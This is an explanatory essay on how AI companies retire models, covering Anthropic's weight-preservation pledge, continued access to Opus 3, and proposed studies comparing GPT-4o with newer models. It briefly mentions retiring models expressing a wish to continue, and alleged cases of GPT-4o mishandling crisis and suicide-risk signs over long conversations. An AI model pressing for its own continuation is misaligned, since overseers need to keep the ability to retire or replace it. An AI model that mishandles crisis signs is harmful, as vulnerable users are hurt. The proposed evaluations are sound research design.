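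In November 2025, Anthropic went further than the other large companies by promising to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses, but did not commit to acting on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised this as more than he had seen from any other AI lab and asked for practical ways to keep some access to the models.

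Since then Anthropic has retired eight models and announced continued public access for one. Opus 3 left regular service on 5 January 2026, but paying users can still choose it in Anthropic's chatbot and developers can apply to use it. The model's interview replies included a wish to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic also gave it a newsletter, whose essays staff review before posting. The company doesn't promise the same for other models. Customers who had built products on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost access on 30 November 2026, after 61 days' notice.

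Keeping a retired model's weights is valuable even if nobody can access the model, because the retirement can still be reversed. If a court or a new study later showed that retiring it had been a mistake, Anthropic could bring it back. Deleting the weights would be irreversible, and storing them costs much less than running them. But Anthropic's promise to keep them lasts only as long as the company, and nobody outside can make Anthropic use them. OpenAI could make the same promise at little expense.

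### Testing the claims while an old model still runs

Several of the disputed points are factual, and a blind test could check one of them, the claim that no newer model is equivalent to GPT-4o. Researchers could recruit 200 people who say they prefer GPT-4o, let each of them talk to it and to a newer model set to a warm tone, and ask which was which. If everyone guessed, about 86 to 114 would usually be right. If 150 were right, that would show that people can tell the models apart, and the researchers could then ask which one had helped more. Outsiders can run this test only with the 2024 snapshots, which OpenAI will close on 14 January 2027. OpenAI could run it with the 2025 version if it still has the weights.

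To compare the models' safety, clinicians could rate conversations from both without knowing which model wrote the replies. The sample should include long conversations, since many of the alleged harms developed over months. OpenAI could also report how many times each model mishandled signs of a crisis per 100,000 conversations containing such signs, so that GPT-4o's popularity would not distort the comparison.

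The next time a company retires a model with no serious safety concerns, it could test what longer notice achieves. Everyone would get the usual notice, and a random half would keep the model for two more months. A month after each group lost access, researchers would ask its members how much work they had redone and how distressed they were. The study would need about 1,350 people in each group to detect a drop from 10% to 7% in the share with serious distress.

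Evaluating the cost argument requires only the company's figure for what it spends to keep one little-used model available for a year. If GPT-4o's remaining users could have covered that cost and the clinicians found the model no more dangerous than its successors, OpenAI would have had little reason to withdraw it from people who were willing to pay. If the clinicians found that it regularly missed signs of suicide risk, rolling back to it would bring back that danger, and preserving the weights for research would be the better choice.
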